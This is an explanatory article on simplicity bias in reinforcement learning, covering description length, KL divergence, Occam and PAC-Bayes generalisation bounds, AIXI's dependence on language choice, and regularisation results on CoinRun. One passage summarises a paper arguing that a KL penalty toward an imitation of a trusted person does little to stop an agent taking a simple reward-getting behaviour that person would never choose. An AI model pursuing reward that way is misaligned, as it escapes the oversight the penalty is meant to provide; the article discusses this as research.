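# Simplicity as an inductive bias in reinforcement learning

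## What does it mean for a reinforcement learner to prefer simplicity?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Its only feedback is a number, the reward. Usually many different ways of behaving earn the same reward during training but perform differently once the situation changes. A simplicity bias is a tendency for training to produce one of the simpler behaviors. Engineers can add this bias deliberately, and neural networks seem to have some of it even without that. Whether it helps depends a good deal on what "simple" means, and researchers use the word for several quantities that do not always rank behaviors the same way.

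### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement learner, or agent, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives a full or partial observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In a platform game, the state is the position of everything in the level, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the actions are button presses.

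One run from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours quick routes, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. Others estimate values first, or learn a model of the environment and plan with it.

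A policy that does well in one level may have learned only that level. Researchers therefore often train agents on games that generate levels at random, then test them on levels they have never met. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) formalises this setup with one distribution for training levels, another for test levels, and no learning in between. When the two distributions are the same, the generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on new ones. An agent that averages 9.5 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 3.5. If the distributions differ, the drop in return combines this gap with the effect of the change in distribution.

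### Three policies and a coin

Imagine a platform game with 500 training levels. Touching a coin earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. In every one of the 500 levels the coin happens to lie at the right-hand end, and walking right is enough to reach it. Three policies collect every coin:

- "Always go right", which takes 10 bits to write down.
- "Move towards the coin", which takes 60 bits.
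- A memorised table that holds one recorded route per level, with all its incidental jumps and pauses. At 20 bits a route, it takes 10,000 bits.

The bit counts are stipulated to make the arithmetic easy. All three policies earn the same training reward. On new levels from the same source, the two short policies still score full marks, but the lookup table has no entries for those levels. If the coin is moved, only "move towards the coin" reliably finds it. "Always go right" has a generalisation gap of zero, yet it does not capture the goal of the game, which is to reach the coin. Real agents in the game CoinRun failed in a similar way.

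A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end at one of these policies when all of them fit the training data equally well. Every learner needs one. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) says that generalising to new situations from only a few training contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that a change which improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. In the coin game, for example, a bias towards short policies protects against the memorised table but also picks "always go right" over the policy that the designer probably wanted.

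An inductive bias can be hard, ruling some solutions out, or soft, allowing every solution but ranking them. An agent with no access to the screen has a hard bias, because it could never learn to move towards the coin, however many levels required it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates a soft bias by fitting a polynomial with very many terms, using a training loss that includes a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of its term. If the data lie on a straight line, training finds a straight line, because it fits them at the lowest penalty. If the data bend, training uses the higher terms only as much as the fit requires. Wilson argues that combining a flexible model with a soft bias towards simple solutions explains much of how neural networks generalise.

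"Prefer" is shorthand for such a ranking. Nothing in the program need represent simplicity at all.

### In what sense a policy explains anything

The usual way to make the ranking exact comes from data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the problem of choosing among competing explanations of data, and equates finding a regularity with being able to write the data down more briefly. A sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over shrinks to a one-line program. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly does not shrink at all, and the shortest program for it has to quote it in full. The minimum description length principle (MDL) chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

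L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data D with the hypothesis in hand. A vague hypothesis is cheap to write down and leaves much of the data to spell out. An elaborate one is expensive and leaves little.

In reinforcement learning, the data are not a fixed list of questions and answers, so applying this idea requires choosing what to explain. A natural choice is the full marks. A policy explains them if following it reproduces them, and the second term is then the length of the corrections needed for the levels where it falls short. A reward function can also explain which outcomes earned reward. "Reward for touching the coin" and "reward for reaching the right-hand end" both account for every point scored in the 500 levels. An explanation in this sense only has to reproduce the record,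 so it may be wrong about the cause or about what the designer intended.

The analogy with ordinary data is also loose in that a policy helps produce the record it explains. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) makes use of this with an agent that can steer towards states where good decisions need little information, as a driver does by keeping a larger distance from the car in front.

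For the three coin policies the second term is zero, so the totals are 10, 60 and 10,000 bits, and MDL selects "always go right". Suppose instead that one level in fifty has its coin elsewhere, and that each correction to "always go right" takes 5 bits, or 0.1 bits per level on average. After N levels its total is 10 + 0.1N bits, while the total for "move towards the coin" stays at 60. The two totals are equal at 500 levels, and beyond that MDL selects "move towards the coin".

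Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive the general form of this trade-off for prediction tasks. Their idealised learner minimises

L(p) + N · D(p* ‖ p)

where p is the model, p* the true distribution of answers and N the number of examples. With little data the first term dominates and a crude cue wins; with more data a costlier and more accurate model pays for itself. More data is not always safer, though. In their analysis a large enough N can also pay for a still more complex model that exploits details peculiar to the training environments.

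The D in that formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which turns up in many reinforcement learning methods. It is the average number of extra bits paid for coding samples from one distribution P with a code made for another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose a policy goes right 90% of the time and left otherwise, while a reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first policy from the reference is about 0.53 bits per decision (with natural logarithms, the unit is the nat). The divergence of the reference from the first policy is about 0.74 bits, so the order matters. When a training method penalizes an agent for deviating from a default policy, the penalty is usually a multiple of the KL divergence from that default.

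### Five places for simplicity

Simplicity can apply to five things in reinforcement learning. The most obvious is the policy, where training may favour a short rule or a smooth function. The second is the representation, the agent's internal summary of its observations. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose camera delivers millions of bits, although steering requires only a few, describing the car's angle and position in its lane. Simplicity can also apply to the sequence of actions, as in a walking gait that repeats itself, or to the objective, as when the designer rewards only collecting a coin. Finally, it can apply to the update to an existing model. Retraining may change a pretrained language model in a simple way, even though the model itself is not simple by any ordinary standard.

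The kind of simplicity a method targets can change how an agent behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) placed agents in a grid where the shortest path to the goal alternates between up and right. One agent was penalized for each action that departed from its usual mix of actions, and it went up first and then right. Agents penalized for action sequences that were hard to compress took the alternating path, because its repeating pattern compresses well.

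### Five measures, and how they disagree

The main measures in use are these:

- Description length, the number of bits needed to write down a policy, model or reward in a language fixed beforehand.
- Weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Share of high frequencies, the part of a function's variation that comes from rapid changes as the input shifts slightly.
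- Information used per decision, or how much the state reveals about the action.
- Number of non-zero rewards in an episode, which describes the objective and says nothing about the policy.

Description length has the firmest theory behind it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the lengths ℓ of all possible rules to satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, the condition for a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. At most 2^k rules can therefore have a length of k bits or less, so short descriptions are scarce. If "always go right" takes 10 bits, for example, no more than 1,024 policies can be as short. The ideal form of the measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. No algorithm can compute it in general, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. But any known description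 gives an upper limit, and for a neural network Wilson uses the size of the stored file.

The information used per decision has a formula of its own, which Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, apply to human choices under the name of policy complexity:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. The result is the average KL divergence between the agent's action distribution in each state and its overall action distribution. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, as does one that acts at random.

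By this measure, "always go right" and "move towards the coin" are equally simple on the training levels, since both press the same button at every step, although one description is six times as long as the other. A rule with a short description can also use a lot of information. If a screen shows one of 256 equally likely numbers and each number has its own button, "press the button with that number" uses 8 bits of information at every decision. A short rule can also have a high frequency. "Jump in even columns, run in odd ones" takes one line to write, but the action changes with every step the agent takes.

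How sparse a reward function is doesn't determine how long its description is. A programming task that gives a reward of 1 for passing a thousand hand-written tests has only one non-zero reward, but its description is very long because it includes every test, whereas a reward of one point for every metre moved to the right is frequent and takes few words to describe.

Weight norm is perhaps the least dependable of the five. In a common type of network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the norm but not the function the network computes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained the image classifier ResNet18 under 27 different settings and compared several measures with the gap between training and test accuracy. A measure of how sharply the network's output bends between data points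 rose with the gap, but the weight norm fell, so networks with smaller weights tended to generalise worse.

There is also some evidence that different measures of complexity agree. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies networks that compute Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. It reports that random weights yield simple functions far more often than complex ones, and that other measures of complexity give similar results. Boolean functions are a simplified setting, however, and the ResNet18 result suggests that the agreement does not carry over to every measure in larger networks.

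### Why counting parameters does not work

The number of parameters, a seemingly obvious measure of a network's complexity, cannot distinguish between the three policies in the coin game. A single network with a million weights could hold any of them, depending on the values of those weights, so the count is the same for all three. Multiplying the count by the bits per parameter does give a valid description length, as Yang and colleagues note, but this is the number of bits needed to store the weights without looking for any pattern in them.

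Parameter count is a misleading measure of complexity even in very small models. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychophysics that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels, Stevens' y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b). Each has two free parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four noisy data points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula still fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can fit many more patterns than Fechner's, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

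In large networks, adding parameters can even make the learned solution simpler. Wilson calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity" and points to findings that larger models, once trained, can take up less memory after compression than smaller ones. One explanation is that extra parameters add more ways to express a simple solution than a complicated one. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes counting only the directions in parameter space that the training data determine. In networks with more parameters than they need, this count tracked test error much better than the raw parameter count did.

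## Why should a simpler policy do better in situations it has not met?

A policy's average return on its training levels estimates its average return over all the levels that the same source could produce. If the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the training levels, the estimate has only ordinary sampling error. Training makes the estimate less reliable because it searches a huge number of policies and keeps one that scored well, and some policies score well by luck. The mathematical case for simplicity is that there are few simple policies, so a search that favours them has fewer chances of picking a lucky one.

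Picking the best of many policies on a few levels can greatly overstate how well it will do on new ones. A policy that succeeds on exactly half of all levels has about a 1 in 780 chance of succeeding on 17 or more of 20 test levels. If a thousand such policies are tested and their results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will do this well. That policy will appear to succeed at least 85% of the time, but it will still succeed on only about half of new levels.

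### The Occam bound

For a single policy, the tool is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the n training levels are independent draws from one source. For a policy fixed in advance, the probability that its training average exceeds its true average by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²)

With 500 levels and ε = 0.1, this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

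Training could have produced many other policies, so the guarantee has to cover them too. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. At most 1,024 policies have descriptions of exactly 10 bits, so the chance that any of them has a training average 0.1 too high is at most 1,024 in 22,000, or just under 5%.

Longer policies are more numerous and need a wider margin. Let δ be the total probability of error that the designer will accept, and give each policy with description length L a share of δ · 2^(−L). Description lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1, so all the shares together come to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a policy's share and solving for ε gives the margin for that policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy then satisfies

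training average − true average ≤ √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

This is the Occam bound. It holds for all policies at once, so it applies whether training chose the policy by gradient descent, evolution or guesswork.

Yang and colleagues prove a sharper version for rules that make no mistakes in training, which is the situation in the coin game. A policy that misses the coin on a fraction ε of all levels gets through n training levels without a miss with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Sharing out δ in the same way gives

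failure rate on new levels ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For the three coin policies, with 500 levels and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give these limits:

| Policy | Length | General bound on the gap | Bound on failures after a perfect training score | Levels needed for a general bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 10 bits | 0.10 | 0.02 | about 500 |
| Move towards the coin | 60 bits | 0.21 | 0.09 | about 2,200 |
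| Memorised table | 10,000 bits | 2.6 | 13.9 | no number is enough |

Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never be as large as 2.6, and the bound does not constrain how the memorised table performs. More levels would not help, because the table grows by 20 bits with every level and the margin never shrinks. But a policy can still do well when its bound is this loose. "Move towards the coin" padded with 9,940 bits of pointless instructions would get the same 2.6 and still collect every coin.

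Considering many more policies loosens the general bound only slightly. Yang and colleagues point out that making a class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the logarithm of its size. For "move towards the coin", an extra 20 bits would raise the bound from 0.21 to 0.24. A designer can therefore let a network express a very wide range of behaviour, provided that the good policies stay short in the chosen language.

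### Short, or merely few

The derivation requires only that the shares add up to no more than δ, not that the descriptions be short. Short descriptions qualify because no language has many of them. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates this with a deliberately arbitrary learner, which numbers all possible rules and chooses only among those whose serial number is a prime no larger than n. There are roughly n / ln n of these, so the chance that any of them with error rate q or more fits all n examples is at most about n(1 − q)ⁿ / ln n, which goes to zero as n grows. Most of those rules have enormous serial numbers and are long programs, but the bound still holds, as it would for a random set of the same size.

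The theorem supports committing, before seeing the data, to a ranking that puts few policies near the top. Someone who chose the language after seeing the 500 levels could give the memorised table a one-bit name, and the bound would no longer apply. The common claim that mathematics has vindicated Occam's razor is therefore too strong. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply in a philosophical debate about these theorems, warns about "decorative prose" in technical papers, meaning sentences that supply a wider context and are held to different standards from the technical findings.

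The bound also does not pick out the policy the designer intended. "Always go right" gets the better guarantee of the two short policies, and neither guarantee applies once somebody moves the coin, because the levels then come from a different source. Yang and colleagues prove that a language model can be perfect on new examples from its training source and still fail on one of the subproblems given alone, because it learned where the answer appears in the surrounding text. With enough training levels that separate the two policies, the shortcut does worse than the intended policy, but the Occam bound does not show whether the training source contains any such levels.

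### Distance from a prior

Neural networks fit awkwardly into this scheme, because writing out a million weights exactly takes millions of bits. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gets around the problem by replacing the code with a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies that the designer chooses before training. Training then produces another distribution, P, and the agent draws its policy from that. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, state the result in terms of cost, where lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ over N training environments,

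expected cost on new environments ≤ training cost + √[ (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

D is the KL divergence, measured here in nats. If P puts all its weight on one policy, and the prior gave that policy probability 2^(−L), then D equals L ln 2 and the bound reduces to the Occam bound with a slightly larger second term. For the two short coin policies, this bound gives 0.12 and 0.22, instead of 0.10 and 0.21.

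The advantage comes when many policies work. Suppose that one policy in a thousand drawn from the prior does well, and that P picks among those in proportion to the prior. The divergence is then ln 1,000 nats, or about 10 bits, however many bits it would take to write down any one of them. By this measure, a network is simple if its weights can all vary a little without hurting performance, even if the exact weights take a lot of space to store. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes it looser.

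Majumdar and colleagues applied the theorem to robots in work they first presented in 2018. They treat each environment, such as an obstacle course or an object to grasp, as one data point. The robot's whole run through an environment replaces a single answer in an ordinary prediction task, and a score for how badly the run went replaces the error. The existing theorem then applies directly. The robot's dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the designers can run a policy in every training environment and record its score.

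Their algorithm minimises the right-hand side of the bound, so the KL term acts as a penalty on complexity, with its strength set by the theorem. For neural networks, P is a bell curve over each weight, and gradient descent adjusts its centre and width. Because a robot either collides or doesn't, the real cost provides no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute. The final guarantee uses the real cost.

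A simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor, trained on 1,000 obstacle courses, was guaranteed to cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision, on average. A simulated arm with a neural-network policy and 2,000 training objects had a guaranteed grasp success rate of 70.6%. A small drone had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated courses, and succeeded in 18 of 20 physical trials. Those results are encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to confirm so precise a figure, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The physical trials also test the transfer from simulation to reality, which the basic theorem doesn't cover.

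*PAC-Bayes Control* extends its limit on expected cost to test environments from a different source, provided that the new source's divergence from the old is at most a known amount B. The limit then includes B as an added term. This extension gives no useful limit for "always go right" when the coin is moved. Training never produces a level with the coin elsewhere, so the divergence of a source that does is infinite. Even if one training level in fifty had its coin elsewhere, a test made up only of those levels would have a divergence of ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats. The limit would then be above 3.9, which is uninformative because costs never exceed 1.

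### When the data are steps in one environment

Many reinforcement learners train in a single environment and have no collection of independent levels. Their data are episodes in which every state depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound for this case. It depends on the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops mattering. For T episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and R, the expected return of the learned distribution falls short of its estimate by at most

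√[ R² (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T (1 − γ²)) · τ · (D(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) ]

The D term is again the penalty for complexity, and slow mixing multiplies it. For example, with rewards up to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. With 1,000 long episodes and 1,000 nats for the final bracket, the margin is about 22 points if the mixing time is 10 steps and about 71 if it is 100 steps.

Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning were much looser because they relied on the errors in each step's value estimate, which compound. The number of samples they required grew in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−4), a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99. Zitouni and colleagues reduce this to (1 − γ)^(−1), a factor of 100, by working with the discounted return directly.

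The PB-SAC algorithm builds the bound into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method. Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects fresh episodes, computes a lower limit on the policy's expected return and adjusts the distribution over weights to raise that limit. On four simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), PB-SAC performed about as well as SAC, and its guarantees tightened as training went on. On HalfCheetah, they became informative within 100,000 steps. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC overtook SAC.

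The prior in PB-SAC moves towards the current policy as training proceeds, because with a fixed prior the KL term grew so large early on that it pulled the policy back towards its starting point and hindered learning. A policy therefore counts as simple when it is close to a recent version of itself, however intricate that version was. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker in practice than in theory, because the mixing time is unknown and PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly rewards stop resembling earlier ones. An estimate that is too low makes the guarantee stronger than is justified, so Zitouni and colleagues lean towards high estimates. They found that the limits stayed meaningful even when the estimate was far too high. The guarantee applies only to new episodes in the same environment, not to new levels.

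### Does Occam's razor apply to actions?

These theorems are about how far to trust a score, not whether the best policy is likely to be simple. There is a good argument that acting well has nothing to do with simplicity.

Occam's razor for hypotheses depends on probabilities summing to one. An observer who becomes more confident that the coin is at the right-hand end must become less confident that it is anywhere else. The supply of short codes is also limited, so it makes sense to save them for the likeliest hypotheses. Expected returns don't have to sum to a fixed total. Learning that jumping is worth 0.9 rather than 0.5 doesn't change the value of running. An agent that knows its expected returns just takes the best action, and a giant table that lists the right action for every observation is exactly as good as a short rule that produces the same actions. On this view, a preference for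 short policies is at best a convenience for the programmer.

The argument is sound for an agent that knows the expected return of every policy. In training, however, the agent has only noisy estimates, and the thousand coin-flipping policies show that picking the highest can mislead it. The Occam bound divides δ, the total probability of being misled, among all the policies under consideration, so scarcity does come back when the agent doesn't know the expected returns. Statisticians make the same trade when they pull an estimate towards a simple model, accepting some bias to remove more noise. This seems to me the most secure of the replies, but it supports keeping the list of candidates short, and simplicity is only one way to choose them.

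Another reply starts from the world. If an environment M has a short description, its best policy π* has one too, because "find the best policy for M" is a fixed instruction of modest length. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity K,

K(π*) ≤ K(M) + c

where c does not depend on the environment. An agent that expects a simple world can therefore expect some optimal policy to be simple, and its razor for policies is inherited from its razor for hypotheses. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, works this way quite literally. The agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in, draws one at random and follows the best policy for that one. If its prior favours simple environments, it will mostly follow policies with short descriptions.

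*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses algorithmic information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. This is a problem in the paper's setting, where a KL penalty discourages an agent from departing from a model trained to imitate a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out much, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. A simple way of getting reward that the person would never choose therefore keeps a fair amount of probability, so the penalty does little to stop the agent from taking it.

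The inequality also has a practical weakness, because a short program can take too long to run. The rules of chess fit on a page, and "search every possible game and play the best move" adds only a line, but no computer can carry it out. A program that must finish in reasonable time needs some heuristic h in place of perfect search. The limit then becomes K(M) + K(h) + c, and a good heuristic may be long. The inequality does imply that a simple world has a simple optimal policy, but it gives no reason to expect any particular simple policy to be good, since "always go left" and "always go right" are equally short even when only one of them reaches the goal.

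A more pragmatic defence is that training could never find a complicated solution, so assuming that a simple one exists helps if it is true and does no harm if it isn't. There is some evidence that training finds simple policies first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learning to reach a goal in a grid went through three phases. It first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the goal where it could, and finally went straight to the goal. At each change of phase, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) dropped quickly, while an estimate of its local learning coefficient rose. This coefficient measures complexity by how little the weights can vary before performance suffers.

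The same experiment is evidence that the assumption can have a downside. By that measure, the best policy was also the most complex of the three, and training found it. A search that stopped at the simpler policies would have achieved a lower return with no benefit in exchange.

Choosing actions can also be treated as a form of prediction. An agent can treat its own future actions as unknowns, assume that things will go well, and infer which actions probably led to that outcome. Choosing a policy is then a kind of inference, so Occam's razor applies. But this assumes a preference for simple policies, as a prior over actions, without explaining why an agent should have that prior. A more modest position is that the razor applies to the parts of a reinforcement learner that predict something, such as its estimates of value. This distinction is less clear in an actor-critic method, which learns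 a policy and a value function together. The pair amounts to a partial hypothesis about the world, since it implies that following the policy from a given state leads to rewards and later states worth as much as the value function predicts. A short pair is then a simple hypothesis, and the usual reasons for preferring simple hypotheses apply.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. "Move towards the coin" might be shorter than "always go right" in a language with a built-in word for "coin". This matters less for prediction than it seems. A program in one language runs in another once someone adds a translator, so switching languages changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor that weights hypotheses by simplicity predicts a computable,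 deterministic sequence of zeros and ones, the complexity of the sequence limits the number of wrong predictions, so a change of language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

No such theorem holds for agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs programming languages in which AIXI misbehaves drastically. AIXI is an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It can go wrong because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. Suppose the shortest program in some language describes a world where any action except sitting still leads to permanent misery. An agent that starts out believing this sits still, so it never sees anything to contradict the belief and keeps it forever.

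Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of language partly determines how agents rank on a proposed measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. With a suitable choice of language, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes that defining a natural language as one that needs only a short translator to run on some reference machine just moves the choice to the reference machine. Exploration is a more useful remedy for a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that such a prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and notes that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. An agent that occasionally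 acts on a less probable hypothesis will eventually try an action it expects to be disastrous and find out whether it is.

This objection affects the Occam bound less than it affects AIXI. The bound's training levels are independent of what the policy does, so the guarantee is valid in any language fixed beforehand, and a bad choice of language only makes it looser. A reinforcement learner that gathers its own data lacks this protection, because if early training favours a simple policy that never visits part of the environment, the learner never collects the data that would overturn that policy.

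### Policies that hedge

A last objection is that the agent may need a more complicated policy precisely because it is uncertain. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) consider an agent that observes the full state of its environment. If it has trained on only a few levels, many environments remain compatible with what it has seen, and it can't tell which of them it is in. The identity of the environment then acts as a hidden part of the state, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from a gap in the agent's knowledge.

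An agent that has learned which keys open which doors may meet a door in an unfamiliar colour. From its training, it might give key A a 60% chance of fitting, key B 30% and key C 10%. With only one try, it should use A, whether its confidence in A is 60% or 99%. With several tries, a policy that always uses the likeliest key will fail at four doors in ten, because it never stops trying A. A policy that remembers its failures and moves on to B and then C will open every door within three tries. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this is why reinforcement learning has to account for the learner's uncertainty, which methods for supervised learning, where each example calls for a single answer, can often ignore. Their algorithm approximates the solution with an ensemble, a group of models used together, and in 2021 it generalised significantly better than existing methods on Procgen, a suite of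 games with randomly generated levels.

The better policy needs a memory and a rule for using it, so its description is longer. This is consistent with the argument from simple worlds if M stands for the whole range of environments the agent might face, with their probabilities. "Find the best policy for this range" is still a short instruction, so the best policy is simple whenever the range is simple to describe. That policy may still be more complex than the best policy for any single environment in the range, and it is usually much harder to compute.

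However, the extra length may earn no more reward in training. Suppose a hedging policy in the coin game is "go right, and if no reward comes, go to the coin", and that it takes 75 bits. It finds the coin wherever someone puts it, but the second half of the rule is never used on the 500 training levels, so the policy earns exactly what "always go right" earns. Its general bound is 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the shorter rule. A learner that minimises description length will drop the second half, which it would need later.

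## How do weight penalties, network design and shorter horizons favour simple policies?

The bounds are a reason to want a simple policy, but few people train agents by minimising a bound. Most add a penalty to an ordinary training objective, pick a network that computes smooth functions at the start of training, or give the agent a shorter horizon than the task requires. These methods often raise scores, but it is harder to show that they do so by making the policy simpler, because they also make training more stable.

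### Weight decay, dropout and normalisation

An L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, adds the squared size of the network's weights to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ w²

In plain gradient descent, the second term shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps restoring its size. Smaller weights usually make the output change less when the input changes slightly. An agent that recognises level 212 by the shade of one background tile needs its output to change sharply with that shade, which the penalty discourages. An L1 penalty uses |w| in place of w² and drives many weights to exactly zero.

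Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, which makes it hard to store a memorised route in a chain of particular units. Normalisation keeps signals in a standard range without adding a penalty. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's output using its mean and spread over a batch of examples, while layer normalisation uses the mean and spread across all the units in a layer for a single example. Batch normalisation also adds some noise, because the output for one example depends on which others share its batch.

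In actor-critic methods, the policy network (the actor) and the value network (the critic) can need very different amounts of detail. For example, when an agent approaches a pit, "jump" may be the right action over a long stretch of ground, while the expected return drops from nearly 1 to 0 within a pixel of the edge.

### CoinRun and the size of the network

The coin game with 500 levels simplifies CoinRun, a benchmark that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to measure overfitting in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In CoinRun, touching an obstacle on the way to the coin ends the episode. The researchers trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels. They compared a network with three convolutional layers (the kind used for images) with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table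 gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Three layers, training | Three layers, new | Deeper, training | Deeper, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 levels, the generalisation gap was 27 points for the shallow network and 19 for the deeper one. A larger version of the deeper network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still, though with diminishing returns.

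The larger networks did not generalise worse, as they should have if parameter count measured complexity. In the table, the shallow network trained on 4,000 levels solved only 90% of those levels, so it had failed to find a good policy, and its limited capacity did not prevent overfitting. With only 100 training levels, however, extra depth made no difference, so the deeper network still needs enough data to find whatever policies it is biased towards.

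Cobbe and colleagues then tried regularising the deeper network on 500 levels. L2 penalties narrowed the gap, most at λ = 10⁻⁴. Dropout helped less and worked best when it switched off a tenth of the units. It also slowed training, so those agents got twice as many steps. Batch normalisation clearly helped. Combining it with an L2 penalty and altered training images was only slightly better than using any one of them alone, which suggests that all three correct much the same fault. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these methods. Every test level also had its coin at the far right, so these scores don't show whether an agent learned to seek coins or to run right.

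### Gains without any new levels

Regularisation can help even when an agent is tested on the task it trained on. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied six regularisation methods to the policy network only, using four algorithms and nine simulated bodies, mostly walkers and humanoids. They counted a method as helpful if its average return minus one standard deviation across five runs exceeded both the unregularised average and a minimum standard, and as harmful if its average plus one standard deviation was below the unregularised average.

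| Method | Improved the return | Harmed the return |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 52.8% | 0% |
| L1 penalty | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.4% | 0% |
| Dropout | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Limiting weights to a fixed range | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| Batch normalisation | 13.9% | 66.7% |

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting less predictably. L2 regularization performed best overall, improving two-thirds of results on hard tasks and a quarter on easy ones. It made no results worse, but this depends on choosing a suitable strength.

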